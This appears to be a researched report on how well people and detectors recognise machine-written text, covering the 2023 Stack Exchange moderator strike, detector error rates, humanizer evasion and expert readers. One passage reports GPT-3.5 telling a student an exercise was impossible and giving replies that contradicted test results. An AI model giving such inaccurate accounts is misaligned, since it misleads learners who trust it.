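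Models do much better when they are judged only on whether their code passes tests. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix reported bugs in existing software, had reached 97% by September 2026. Models can also answer questions better than people do. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 3.3 out of 5 on beginners' questions, while teachers writing under normal time pressure scored 2.9. The 2023 study had no such comparison with humans, and this one suggests that beginners who insist on a human answer may now get a worse one.

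Syntax errors have stayed rare. *CodeEval* (2026) found that, on average, 1.8% of the programs various models wrote had syntax errors, while 12.4% had faulty logic or errors that appear only when the program runs. *MultiAIGCD* (2025) found that programs in every language it covered failed most often by running normally but giving the wrong output. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but a quick look at the code still won't reveal most of them.

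### Do people catch the remaining errors?

The best evidence comes from an experiment with 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed them short functions with assertions, which are lines of code that check whether a function's output is right. A programmer who trusts the assertions can test a function without reading all of it. The participants judged whether each assertion was correct.

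The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what guessing would achieve. They were equally confident in both cases, at around 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. More experienced programmers did no better. People who wrongly accepted an assertion took 97 seconds on average, while those who caught the error took 123.

The most extreme case involved a function that returned the items two lists shared, sorted and without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct output is [1]. The incorrect assertion did not remove repeats from the first list, so it would have rejected that output and accepted [1, 1]. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion realised it was wrong, whereas 92% recognised the correct assertion for the same function.

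The experiment shows how experienced people handle a model's plausible mistakes. It doesn't measure how often current models make such mistakes, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions. But there is no obvious reason why experienced people would find a newer model's mistakes easier to spot.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 assertions, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers are as accurate as these programmers. They would reject 49 of the wrong assertions and about 235 of the 900 correct ones, so more than four in five of their rejections would be mistaken. Of the assertions they accepted, 7% would be wrong, compared with 10% before the review. If the model improved and the reviewers didn't, a larger share of their rejections would be mistaken.

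Adding a written explanation did not help the programmers, even when it described the assertion exactly. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion checked, they were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with none. This fits earlier experiments on AI advice, described in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), which found that explanations can make people rely more on an AI system whether or not it is right. Making people work on a problem before they see the AI's answer reduces this effect, but it takes effort that many people use a chatbot to avoid.

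It's less clear how much expertise helps. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students reported catching obvious errors in subjects they knew, and the researchers suggest that students miss subtle errors in unfamiliar subjects. Kaufman and Murali found no benefit from general programming experience, but that is different from knowing the specific topic of an answer. The students' reports can't settle this, because they leave out any errors the students didn't notice.

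Beginners sometimes trust a model over clear evidence that it is wrong. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes an experiment with exercises designed to make GPT-3.5 fail. After several failed attempts, one student got a reply that the exercise was impossible and closed the session. Other students got replies that contradicted the automatic test results. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a software engineering student described checking one model's answer by asking another, which "kept giving similar answers". Agreement between two models is weak evidence if both have learned the same mistake.

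Running tests is more promising, because a program either passes or fails, however well the model explains it. *Between the Commits* examined a project in which 14% of the checked steps introduced an error, but the AI's own tests caught these errors before the code became part of the program. Such tests are only as good as their assertions, though, and anyone checking those assertions faces the same task as the 86 programmers.

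## Stack Exchange's dispute over detectors and the moderators' strike of 2023

By April 2023, 18 communities on the Stack Exchange network had banned machine-written text, according to *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026). On 29 May, the network's operator privately told its volunteer moderators to stop suspending people for posting such text. Staff had tested some detectors and concluded that moderators were probably punishing many innocent users. Moderators replied that they didn't rely on detectors, and a week later many went on strike.

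### The private instruction

Stack Exchange (2023) published the full instruction on 26 July, during the strike. Staff had run detectors on posts from before ChatGPT's release, which people had almost certainly written. The detectors flagged 32% of these posts, plus or minus 6 percentage points. When staff counted only posts that several detectors flagged, the figure fell to 12%, plus or minus 7. The company considered both figures too high to justify even a warning message.

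Staff also compared each country's share of suspensions for using GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT, with its share of participation on the network. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions as their participation would suggest, users in Bangladesh 2.7 times, users in India 1.75 times and users in the United States 0.6 times. The company cited research in which detectors wrongly flagged much of the English written by non-native speakers as machine-written. It concluded that the tools had probably biased the moderators' decisions, though it didn't think any moderator was consciously biased.

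From then on, moderators could accept only a user's voluntary admission as evidence, and they weren't allowed to ask for one. Mentioning ChatGPT use might not count unless the user said they had used it on the site or for that particular post. Obvious leftovers in a pasted answer, such as ChatGPT's remark about its knowledge cutoff, counted as an admission. Moderators had to ignore or decline any flag that relied on a detector or on intuition.

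Moderators could still suspend someone for posting many poor answers, as long as they gave poor quality as the reason. But someone had to check the answers to show that they were poor, and the ban was meant to avoid that work.

On 30 May the company posted a shorter public version, which said it had asked moderators to apply "a very strict standard of evidence" before suspending anyone. Moderators who had read both immediately complained that the two didn't match, but they couldn't publish the private one. Anyone who had seen only the public version could easily have thought the moderators were refusing a modest request.

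### How many flags would be wrong?

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are machine-written and a detector catches 90 of them. If its false positive rate is 32%, it also flags 288 of the 900 human-written answers, so 76% of its 378 flags are wrong. A moderator who suspended everyone the detector flagged would mostly be suspending people who wrote their own answers.

The table shows the share of flags that are wrong for other amounts of machine-written text and for three false positive rates, assuming that the detector catches 90% of machine-written answers. The company later said that roughly 2% was the highest false positive rate it could consider.

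| Machine-written answers among 1,000 | Share of wrong flags at a 32% false positive rate | At 12% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 93% | 69% |
| 100 | 76% | 55% | 17% |
| 500 | 26% | 12% | 2% |
| 800 | 8% | 3% | under 1% |

The last two columns probably overstate how much machine-written text a detector would catch, because a stricter test usually misses more of it.

Which rows apply depends on how common machine-written text is among the answers that someone runs through the detector. The top rows apply if a volunteer tests every new answer on the site, but the bottom rows may be closer if a moderator tests only the posts of a new user who has just published six long answers in ten minutes. We therefore can't work out from the company's 32% how many suspensions were wrong, even if moderators had used these detectors for every decision.

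The company confused the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong when it discussed moderators who use two detectors and act if either one flags a post. It first estimated a "baseline error rate of around 50%" for this method, then said this meant that half of the flagged posts could be human-written.

The 50% is a false positive rate, and the company's other figures give nearly the same number. If each of two detectors flags 32% of human-written posts, and both flag the same 12%, then 32 + 32 − 12 = 52% of the posts are flagged by at least one detector. The company's test also couldn't have measured what share of flags were wrong, because people had written every post in the sample, which made every flag wrong.

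This mistake didn't always help the company's argument. Suppose the two detectors together catch 95% of machine-written answers and wrongly flag 50% of human ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers are machine-written, 83% of the flags are wrong, which is far worse than the company's restated figure. If 800 are machine-written, only 12% of the flags are wrong.

Detectors have improved a great deal since then. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that the detector Pangram wrongly flagged none of 495 human-written texts. The texts were blog posts, fiction and scientific writing, and answers to programming questions may be harder to classify.

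### The moderators' replies

user162327, writing about Stack Overflow's moderation, said that detectors had not been a primary factor in removing posts, and for most or all of the moderators not a factor at all. It had been obvious since about the second week that the tools were unreliable. Journeyman Geek, a moderator elsewhere on the network, replied under the instruction that many users had run detectors to confirm a hunch before flagging a post. Moderators then made their own decision from other evidence, such as the writing style and how quickly the user was posting.

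Someone who has written short, slangy answers for years might suddenly post five polished essays in ten minutes, on five unrelated programming languages. One such essay wouldn't prove much, but the five together would be hard to explain unless a machine wrote them. A detector that checks one text at a time can't use this evidence.

*The Double-edged Effect* partly contradicts the moderators, because it describes the communities as using detectors along with moderators' judgement. Both accounts may be partly right. A commenter on the company's instruction said that some moderators and experienced users had tried the tools, ignored any score below 90%, and later mostly lost interest. So detectors probably had some influence, especially in the early months and through users' flags. But the company wrote the instruction without asking moderators how they worked.

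The company also told moderators that users had learned from detectors what GPT "sounds" like, which would make their intuition unreliable too. Several people replied that they had never used a detector. One said they recognized ChatGPT answers because the answers contained invented facts and missed the point of the question.

Moderators also had a good objection to the country figures. Different suspension rates would show bias only if people in every country were equally likely to post machine-written answers. If 90 of 1,000 people answering questions in one country and 30 of 1,000 in another pasted in ChatGPT's replies, moderators who made no mistakes would suspend three times as many people in the first country. One user pointed to Stack Overflow's own 2023 survey, in which 84% of respondents from India used AI tools or planned to, the highest share of any country. The survey doesn't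 show that they pasted the output into answers, but it makes equal use across countries less plausible.

Some cases don't fit clearly into either category. Another user, ColleenV, said that people might write an answer themselves and have a language model translate it or improve the English. The answer could then look machine-written even though the ideas were the poster's own, and this would presumably be more common in countries where English is a second language. The company's ratios can't distinguish these people from those who pasted in a whole answer, or from honest writers whose formal English looked suspicious. The figures were a good reason to investigate, and only the company had the location data to do it.

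### The company's second analysis

Philippe, the company's vice-president of community management, published more data on 7 June in *GPT on the platform*. Staff had tested a detector from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on 500 answers posted before ChatGPT's release, each at least 400 characters long. The detector scores each text from 0 to 1, and the user chooses the threshold for flagging it.

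| Lowest score that counts as a flag | Human-written answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 18% |
| 0.90 | about 8% |
| 0.97 | 5% |
| 0.9975 | 2% |

The 32% in the private instruction came from this detector and another, ZeroGPT, at the 0.50 cut-off. Moderators found that cut-off absurd, because it treats a text as machine-written even when the detector's score only slightly favors that conclusion. But Philippe warned that a detector might catch much less machine-written text at a higher cut-off. He didn't report how much it would catch, so his figures weren't enough to work out how many flags would be wrong in practice.

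One commenter suggested testing several posts by the same person. At the 0.90 cut-off, the detector wrongly flags one in 13 human-written answers. If its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag three answers by one honest writer about once in 2,200 cases. But the private instruction had raised the possibility that a detector that misjudges one of a person's answers is more likely to misjudge the others, which is plausible if it reacts to the person's style. It would then wrongly flag all three much more often.

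The company based its main argument on suspensions of people who posted at least three answers in a week. Before the ban, moderators suspended about 0.4% of them within three weeks, and after the ban they suspended 6.6%. Philippe calculated that if all those suspensions were correct, the site must have received at least 330 machine-written answers a week. The company's own estimate was only 70 to 100, so he concluded that many of the suspensions were probably mistaken.

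Stack Exchange staff used saved drafts to estimate the number of machine-written answers. The site automatically saves a draft a few seconds after someone stops typing, so a person who pastes in a finished answer usually leaves fewer drafts than one who writes it on the site. Many honest users also leave few drafts, for example because they write in another program, so staff looked at changes in the overall draft ratio instead of judging individual posts. They estimated about 700 machine-written answers a week in early 2023, or 2.5% of all answers, followed by a steep fall.

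Users quickly pointed out that the company's estimate can fall while the number of machine-written answers stays the same, because someone who pastes in a ChatGPT answer and then changes a few words to disguise it will leave more drafts. The company had checked its method against other measures only in the early months, before many people had a reason to hide what they were doing. One commenter reported finding a user who had posted 14 obvious ChatGPT answers in the past hour, about as many as the company thought the whole site received in a day.

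The figure of 330 is also not a true minimum. If someone writes three answers by hand one week, pastes in ChatGPT answers two weeks later and is then correctly suspended, the company's calculation counts the first three as machine-written too.

It would also have been hard to check the draft estimate by running a detector on every answer and measuring how much the number of flags had risen since 2022. In a discussion recorded in *Timeline for GPT on the platform* (2023), the user Wrzlprmft explained that this method fails when machine-written text is rare. If 1% of answers were machine-written, a detector that catches 90% of them and has an 18% false positive rate would flag 18.7% of all answers. That increase of 0.7 percentage points is smaller than the 3.4-point margin of error in the false positive rate.

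kaya3 asked why the company had chosen more than two answers, within one week, and suspension within three weeks. These precise limits looked like cherry-picking, and the company hadn't shown whether others would give the same result. Another commenter wanted to know how many of the suspended users had new accounts. If one person kept opening accounts to post ChatGPT answers, each account could add another "frequent answerer" to the figures, and moderators would be right to suspend all of them.

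Philippe also suggested that suspensions were helping to drive frequent answerers away. About 7% of frequent answerers were suspended, and 32% of those in any week had also been active at that level in the previous eight weeks. Multiplying these figures gives an expected weekly loss of 2.2%, close to the 2.4% fall the company observed. The calculation assumes that moderators suspended regulars as often as newcomers. Even if they did, the result would be the same whether or not the suspensions were justified.

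The company dismissed the simpler explanation, that there were fewer questions to answer, because the number of questions per frequent answerer was rising. But that ratio also rises when questions fall more slowly than answerers do. If answerers fell from 2,000 to 1,000 and questions from 24,000 to 16,000, each answerer would have 16 questions instead of 12, even though a third of the questions had gone. One user found that the weekly loss of frequent answerers was 4.2 times as fast after ChatGPT's release as before it, and the loss of frequent askers 5.0 times as fast. Suspensions for posting ChatGPT answers can't easily explain why people stopped asking questions.

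Philippe admitted that the proportion of mistaken suspensions might still be small. He couldn't list any definite mistakes, because the company believed nobody could tell whether ChatGPT had written a given post. Moderators had offered to take a blind test of whether they could, but staff hadn't yet given them one.

### The strike

Moderators began organising the strike on a private Discord server on 1 June, as Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Didn’t Start the Fire*. They published an open letter on 5 June and stopped moderating. The Decoder counted 122 signatures early on. The signatories feared that wrong answers and plagiarism would fill the sites, and warned that this would "drive the value of the sites to zero" (IT Brew, *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow*, 2023).

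Spam and unhandled flags piled up, especially on big sites like Stack Overflow. The volunteers who run SmokeDetector, a program that finds spam across the network, had also switched it off. The strikers wanted the company to withdraw the new rule, publish the private instruction and consult them before making major changes. In June the company stopped publishing its regular free archive of everything users had written, and the strikers soon added this to their complaints.

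The complaints began long before ChatGPT. In *Why I'm signing the Stack Overflow strike letter* (2023), a former community manager starts the list of key events in September 2019, when the company removed the moderator Monica Cellio. Wu and colleagues analysed 2,070 messages about the strike and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. Many of them brought up Cellio's removal, which came without warning or a clear explanation and led several moderators to resign in protest. A former moderator told the researchers that there probably wouldn't have been a strike if the AI problem had arisen in 2015, when people still trusted the company.

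Wu and colleagues conclude that AI set off the strike but wasn't its only cause. They did the interviews between August 2024 and April 2025, so people may have remembered the older grievances differently after the strike. They also recruited partly through the strikers' Discord server, and everyone they interviewed from the company's side had already left the company. Still, the messages from 2023 contain the same complaints, and moderators who already distrusted the company would plausibly react badly to two versions of one policy.

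Each side chose three negotiators, who talked for several weeks on a private Discord server with neutral administrators. They announced an agreement on 2 August. Moderators on strike voted 50 to 0 to end it, and the general call to strike ended on 7 August. The network had 541 moderators, so the vote doesn't show what most of them thought.

The company agreed to let moderators remove machine-written posts again and to keep publishing the archive. It promised to give moderators at least seven business days to comment on any new binding network-wide policy. Staff could no longer order moderators to take action affecting ordinary users unless a public policy supported it. The company also agreed to warn people about the ban when they pasted text into the answer box, because many users whom moderators had warned or suspended hadn't known about it.

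The negotiators also discovered why staff had found so many appeals impossible to verify. Under the company's internal guidance, staff were almost never to contact a moderator about a decision, while moderators assumed that staff would ask them for their reasons. Stack Overflow's moderators could find only three occasions when staff had consulted them about an appeal over AI use. In one, the user had admitted using ChatGPT, and in another, the moderators convinced staff that the posts were machine-written. The third was less clear, but staff agreed that the user probably hadn't written the answers specifically for the questions. Three cases are too few to judge the accuracy of all the suspensions, but staff could easily have learned more by asking the moderators.

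### One strong sign or several weak ones

In early August, Stack Exchange replaced the self-admission rule with an interim one. In the announcement, it apologized to moderators who felt it had accused them of racism. The new rule let moderators act on one strong sign of machine writing or several weak ones. A strong sign was an almost conclusive feature that people don't produce themselves, while weak signs were often but not always due to a language model. Moderators didn't have to record the signs each time, but they had to be able to name them if staff asked. They also had to warn a user first and suspend them only if they continued.

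Combining several weak "tells", features of wording, formatting or posting behaviour that people take as signs of machine writing, can work well. Suppose 10% of answers are machine-written, and a certain tell is five times as common in them as in human-written answers. Among answers with that tell, there are 5 machine-written ones for every 9 human-written ones, so 36% are machine-written. Among answers with three such tells, if the tells occur independently, the ratio is 125 to 9, so 93% are machine-written.

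But tells often occur together. Someone who learned formal English at school may write complete sentences, polite introductions and tidy lists in the same answer. If three tells always appear together, the second and third add no information, and the chance that a machine wrote the answer is still 36%. A moderator who treated them as independent would be far too confident, especially when judging the writers the company had worried about.

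The rule was meant to last until a working group of moderators, staff and other users recommended a permanent one. The group also had to develop the lists of signs. Members could propose new signs, which went through several stages of accuracy testing, and an employee had to approve each one before moderators could use it. This process was much more careful than the company's decision in May, which staff had made without asking moderators how they worked.

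### Keeping the signs secret

The lists of signs were secret. After a vote among moderators on Discord, the strikers' negotiators asked the company not to publish them, although striking moderators had just spent two months objecting to a private policy. The company was willing to release some of the signs if moderators wanted it to, but Philippe personally advised against this.

Moderators feared that people would use a published list of signs to disguise machine-written answers. If the list included a stock closing sentence, for example, people could delete it in a second. The network already kept its exact criteria for detecting voting fraud secret for the same reason. One supporter of secrecy also argued that the signs should be separate from the official policy, because models change and moderators would need to update the signs much faster than the company could revise a policy.

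Keeping the signs secret makes it harder for an innocent person to appeal. If a moderator suspends someone for several weak signs, the user can't offer an innocent explanation for them, such as that they are common among people who learned English in Pakistan. One user complained that for everyone except moderators this was "just a secret and empty policy". Another suggested publishing at least the obvious signs, such as an answer that begins by describing its author as a large language model, but a third replied that nobody would learn anything new from those.

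The agreement dealt with the worst feature of the May instruction, which was that the public version misled readers about the private one. Now everyone could read the general rule, and only the details were secret. Staff could also check whether an answer had the signs a moderator claimed, but that check can't show whether the signs themselves are reliable. If formal English were on the list, a moderator could suspend an honest writer for it, and staff would find that the moderator had followed the rule.

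The company could look for such mistakes without publishing the list by testing the signs on posts whose authorship is known. It could then report, for instance, how often moderators using the signs wrongly suspect native and non-native speakers. This would give outsiders some reason to trust the system, although it wouldn't tell individual users what they had been accused of.

### Testing the moderators

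The settlement also committed the company to testing how well moderators recognise machine-written text. In September 2023, the company began by showing them screenshots of answers, some from Stack Overflow and some by GPT-4. Moderators objected that they normally saw the question and the user's other posts. They also objected that GPT-4 required payment, while most people posting machine-written answers at the time used free chatbots.

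Some moderators then tested how well people could spot machine-written posts on a copy of a question-and-answer site, as described in *Moderator-run AI detection accuracy experiment results*. The 33 volunteers, 11 of them current moderators, could see the question, the times of posting and the user's history. They scored 92% on human-written posts and 74% on machine-written ones, with partial credit for judgments that were nearly right. Moderators did about as well as other users. The volunteers came from the groups most interested in the subject, and the machine-written posts came from 2023 chatbots.

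A moderator would presumably suspend someone only when fairly sure, so the confident judgements are the most relevant. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5. With a confidence of 4 or 5, they wrongly suspected AI involvement in about 2.6% of all judgements of human-written posts and correctly identified machine-written posts in about 49% of all judgements of such posts. If 100 of 1,000 answers were machine-written, moderators with this record who looked at every answer would catch 49 and wrongly suspect about 23 human-written ones, so roughly a third of their suspicions would be mistaken. If half of the answers were machine-written, about 5% of their suspicions would be mistaken.

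## How accurately detectors and practised readers recognise machine-written text

The detectors that Stack Exchange tried in 2023 wrongly flagged 32% of human-written posts as machine-written. In several large tests from 2026, the commercial detector Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one text in a thousand, but it can miss most of the text from an unfamiliar model. Some people who use chatbots a lot are very good at recognising machine-written articles, though most readers do little better than guessing.

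### Predictability scores and trained classifiers

Some detectors score how predictable a text is, using a language model to calculate how likely each word was given the words before it. Since models write by choosing likely words, their text tends to be more predictable than human writing. The usual measure is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the words' probabilities. Four words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 have a perplexity of about 2.8, while a less likely set, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/100, 1/4 and 1/50, has a perplexity of about 14. A simple detector flags every text whose perplexity is below a cut-off. According to Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero also uses "burstiness", which is how much the predictability varies across a text.

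Other detectors are classifiers. Their developers collect human-written texts, have language models write about the same topics, and train a program to tell the two apart. Because the topics match, the program has to learn differences in style. OpenAI built a detector this way. Pangram is also a classifier, and its developers search for human-written texts that it wrongly flags and retrain it on them.

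Both methods produce a score, so their error rates depend on the cut-off.

Short posts are difficult because each word is only weak evidence. If the words' surprise scores were independent, their average would vary by chance four times as much for a 25-word comment as for a 400-word answer. Edited text is also difficult because it mixes two styles. New models are a problem for classifiers in particular, because a classifier learns patterns from the output of the models in its training data, and a new model's output may have different patterns.

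### The tools of 2023

OpenAI released its detector in January 2023 and withdrew it in July because of its low accuracy. The company reported in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) that the detector caught 26% of machine-written texts in a "challenge set" and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers were machine-written, it would flag 26 of them and 81 human-written answers, so 76% of its flags would be wrong. That share is as bad as in the earlier example of a detector with a 32% false positive rate, because OpenAI's caught so few machine-written texts. The company also warned that the detector was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and unreliable on code, which made it unsuitable for much of Stack Overflow.

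There was good evidence at the time for the worry that detectors would wrongly flag non-native writers. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers wrote for the TOEFL English test and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the eighth-graders'. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one. US government research agencies and private foundations funded the work.

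Liang and colleagues suspected that the TOEFL writers' smaller vocabulary made their essays more predictable. When they asked ChatGPT to make the word choices sound more like a native speaker's, the average false positive rate fell to 12%, so the detectors were more likely to accept a TOEFL essay as human after a chatbot had rewritten it. When they had ChatGPT simplify the wording of the eighth-graders' essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%.

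The samples were small, and the two groups of essays differed in more than the writers' native language. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) avoided the second problem in *Style as a Confound* by comparing academic manuscripts by non-native speakers before and after professional editing. They tested 13 publicly available detectors on documents from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three researchers.

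The detectors' false positive rates on manuscripts from before ChatGPT ranged from 0% to 100%. The four simplest predictability scores flagged nearly everything at their standard cut-offs. Editing lowered the false positive rate from 17% to 8% for MAGE, a classifier, but raised it from 25% to 32% for Fast-DetectGPT, a predictability-based detector. People had written and edited these texts, so the detectors were reacting to style.

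Binoculars, which compares the probabilities from different language models, flagged almost none of the manuscripts. But a detector that rarely flags any text can get the same result. In a separate test of 300 articles, Binoculars at its cautious setting caught only 40% of the machine-written ones.

### Audits of commercial detectors

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and an older open one on 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020. Four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each wrote a counterpart to every passage. Two University of Chicago research centres and Google's cloud research programme funded the study.

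The table shows results for two of the detectors. The ranges for missed text run from the model whose text was easiest to detect to the hardest of the four.

| Type of text | Average words | Pangram: wrongly flagged | Pangram: missed | GPTZero: wrongly flagged | GPTZero: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 80 | 0.5% | 0–0.5% | 2.4% | 0.5–5% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8% | 0–2% | 1.0% | 2–7% |
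| Blog posts | 199 | 0% | 0–1% | 0.5% | 0–4.5% |
| News | 460 | 0.1% | 0–0.3% | 1.0% | 0–1.7% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Novels | 967 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0–3.2% |

Pangram and GPTZero both did worst on product reviews of under 50 words, about the length of a forum comment. Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of the human-written reviews and missed at most 1.5% of the machine-written ones. GPTZero wrongly flagged 3% and missed up to 13%.

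These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose, for each detector and type of text, the cut-off that worked best on the test passages themselves. A forum can't do this, since it doesn't know who wrote its posts. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5, Pangram flagged no human-written passages and missed 1.3–2.7% of the machine-written ones, depending on the model. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.7% and missed 0.3–2.9%. Accuracy fell most for the third commercial detector, Originality.ai, which missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's passages, compared with at most 4.4% for any type of text when the cut-offs were tuned.

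Results for the same product also vary widely between tests. Pangram's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) gave Originality.ai a false positive rate of 9.2%. Jabarian and Imas measured 0.1% at the fixed cut-off. In Epoch AI's 2026 test, Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 of 495 texts, or 3.8%, as The Decoder reports. The texts and versions differed, so this doesn't prove that Pangram treated its rival unfairly, but a company that tests its own product can choose the conditions. A moderator would learn more from trying a detector on a few thousand of the forum's old posts.

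Only a large test can show that a detector's false positive rate is very low. If a detector wrongly flags none of *n* human-written texts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human-written texts, so the true rate for either could be as high as about 1.5%. Pangram also wrongly flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 texts, which lowers its upper limit to about 0.6%.

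In a much larger test by Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (*Frontier models need only one text*, 2026), Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human-written English documents and caught 97% of fully machine-written ones. One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs, but other tests found similarly few false positives. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from before machine-written text was common.

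A false positive rate this low changes the calculation in the 2023 dispute. Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 answers are machine-written and that a detector catches 97% of them, with a false positive rate of 0.03%, the highest rate consistent with Desai and colleagues' result. About 3% of its flags would be wrong, compared with 97% at a false positive rate of 32%.

Forum posts would probably be harder to classify, though. The documents in Desai and colleagues' collection averaged 751 words, and the researchers left non-English texts out of the false positive test. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that Pangram 4 caught only 71% of non-English machine-written text.

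General-purpose chatbots have also become good detectors. In an early 2025 test, GPT-4o caught 71% of machine-written articles and wrongly flagged 7% of human-written ones when simply asked who wrote them. By November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon matched Pangram's 97% and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 documents. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents at $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. A chatbot can also list the passages that made a text look machine-written, which gives an accused writer something specific to answer.

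Even good detectors sometimes disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes running GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as machine-written. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which only Pangram labelled as machine-written. Nobody knew which articles really were machine-written, so the comparison can't show which detector was wrong.

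### Edited text, disguises and new models

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes a test of AI detectors on research abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and on versions that a language model had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions and GPTZero 38%, while neither flagged any of the originals. These flags are mistakes if a forum bans only text that a machine mainly wrote, but correct if it bans any AI editing. Moderators therefore have to decide what their rule covers before they can judge a detector's accuracy.

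Some detectors have a "mixed" label for text that is partly machine-written, but it is less reliable. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero rarely gave the label "AI" to college admissions essays written before ChatGPT. The false positive rate rose considerably when "mixed" labels counted too. It was also higher per applicant than per essay, because each applicant had submitted several. The same problem is larger for regular forum users, who write many posts. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of posts and its mistakes are independent, someone who writes 50 posts has a 39% chance of at least one false flag. If it wrongly flags 0.03%, the chance is 1.5%.

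People can also disguise machine-written text with "humanizers", programs that rewrite it to avoid detection. When Jabarian and Imas used one called StealthGPT, GPTZero missed around half or more of the passages for most types of text, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. But in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, humanizing defeated both detectors more than 96% of the time. Epoch AI instead gave models five passages by a real author to imitate, and The Decoder reports that detection rates fell sharply. A forum user could do this with their own old answers, which would also remove the sudden change of style that moderators look for.

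New models can escape detection even when nobody tries to disguise their text. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models reduce each of 4,000 pre-ChatGPT abstracts to bullet points and write a new abstract from them. They then trained classifiers and set them to wrongly flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

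A classifier typically caught 99.9% of a model's rewrites when it had been trained on rewrites by that same model. When trained only on the same company's earlier models, it usually still caught over 85%, but it caught only 27% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 4% of those by Muse-Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026. These two models' vocabularies had changed the most from their predecessors'. Classifiers trained on OpenAI's three latest models also missed nearly all rewrites by the older GPT-4, catching at most 0.2%.

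Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways to detect text from every model. One was to run all 23 classifiers and count an abstract as machine-written if any of them flagged it. This caught nearly all the machine-written abstracts but wrongly flagged 12% of the human-written ones. The other was a single classifier trained on text from all the models, which wrongly flagged about 1% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

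Pangram 3.3.2, which the company retired in September 2026, wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. It caught 93.5% of GPT-5's rewrites but only 20% of Muse-Glimmer's. Desai and colleagues found that a newer version caught 97% of texts whose content and wording both came from a machine. In the rewritten abstracts, the content was human and only the wording was the model's.

Together, the tests suggest that a flag from the best detectors is now strong evidence that a machine wrote the text, at least for English prose longer than a few sentences. The absence of a flag is weaker evidence that a person wrote it, because people can evade a detector by choosing a model it misses or by disguising the text.

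### Readers who know the style

Most people are bad at recognising machine-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) list several studies from 2020 and 2021 in which untrained readers could not do it reliably, although a few individuals did very well. They wanted to know who those individuals might be.

Researchers hired nine native English speakers through a freelancing site to read articles of under 1,000 words. Some came from American newspapers and magazines, and a language model wrote a counterpart to each with the same title and subtitle. The readers saw the articles in random order, judged whether a person or a model had written each one, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their decision. The US National Science Foundation and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy supported the study, and Pangram and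 GPTZero provided free use of their detectors.

Four of the readers never used chatbots, or didn't use them for writing. They identified 57% of the machine-written articles in the first batch of 60, but also wrongly suspected 52% of the human-written ones, so they did little better than guessing. Their average confidence was still 4.0. The other five, who often used chatbots for writing or editing, identified 93% of the machine-written articles and wrongly suspected about 4% of the human-written ones, with an average confidence of 4.4.

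The five experienced readers then judged 240 more articles, some by newer models and some disguised. Their majority verdict was wrong on one of the 300 articles they judged in total. Pangram was the only detector in the study that did about as well.

Individual readers were less dependable than the majority vote. One identified only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, then OpenAI's newest model, and none of the disguised ones, because they took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. Another wrongly suspected 30% of the human-written articles in the batch that included Claude's articles. Voting works well when readers make different mistakes. If five readers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 99% of the time. These readers looked for different things, including word choice, the article's flow and whether the quotations sounded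 natural.

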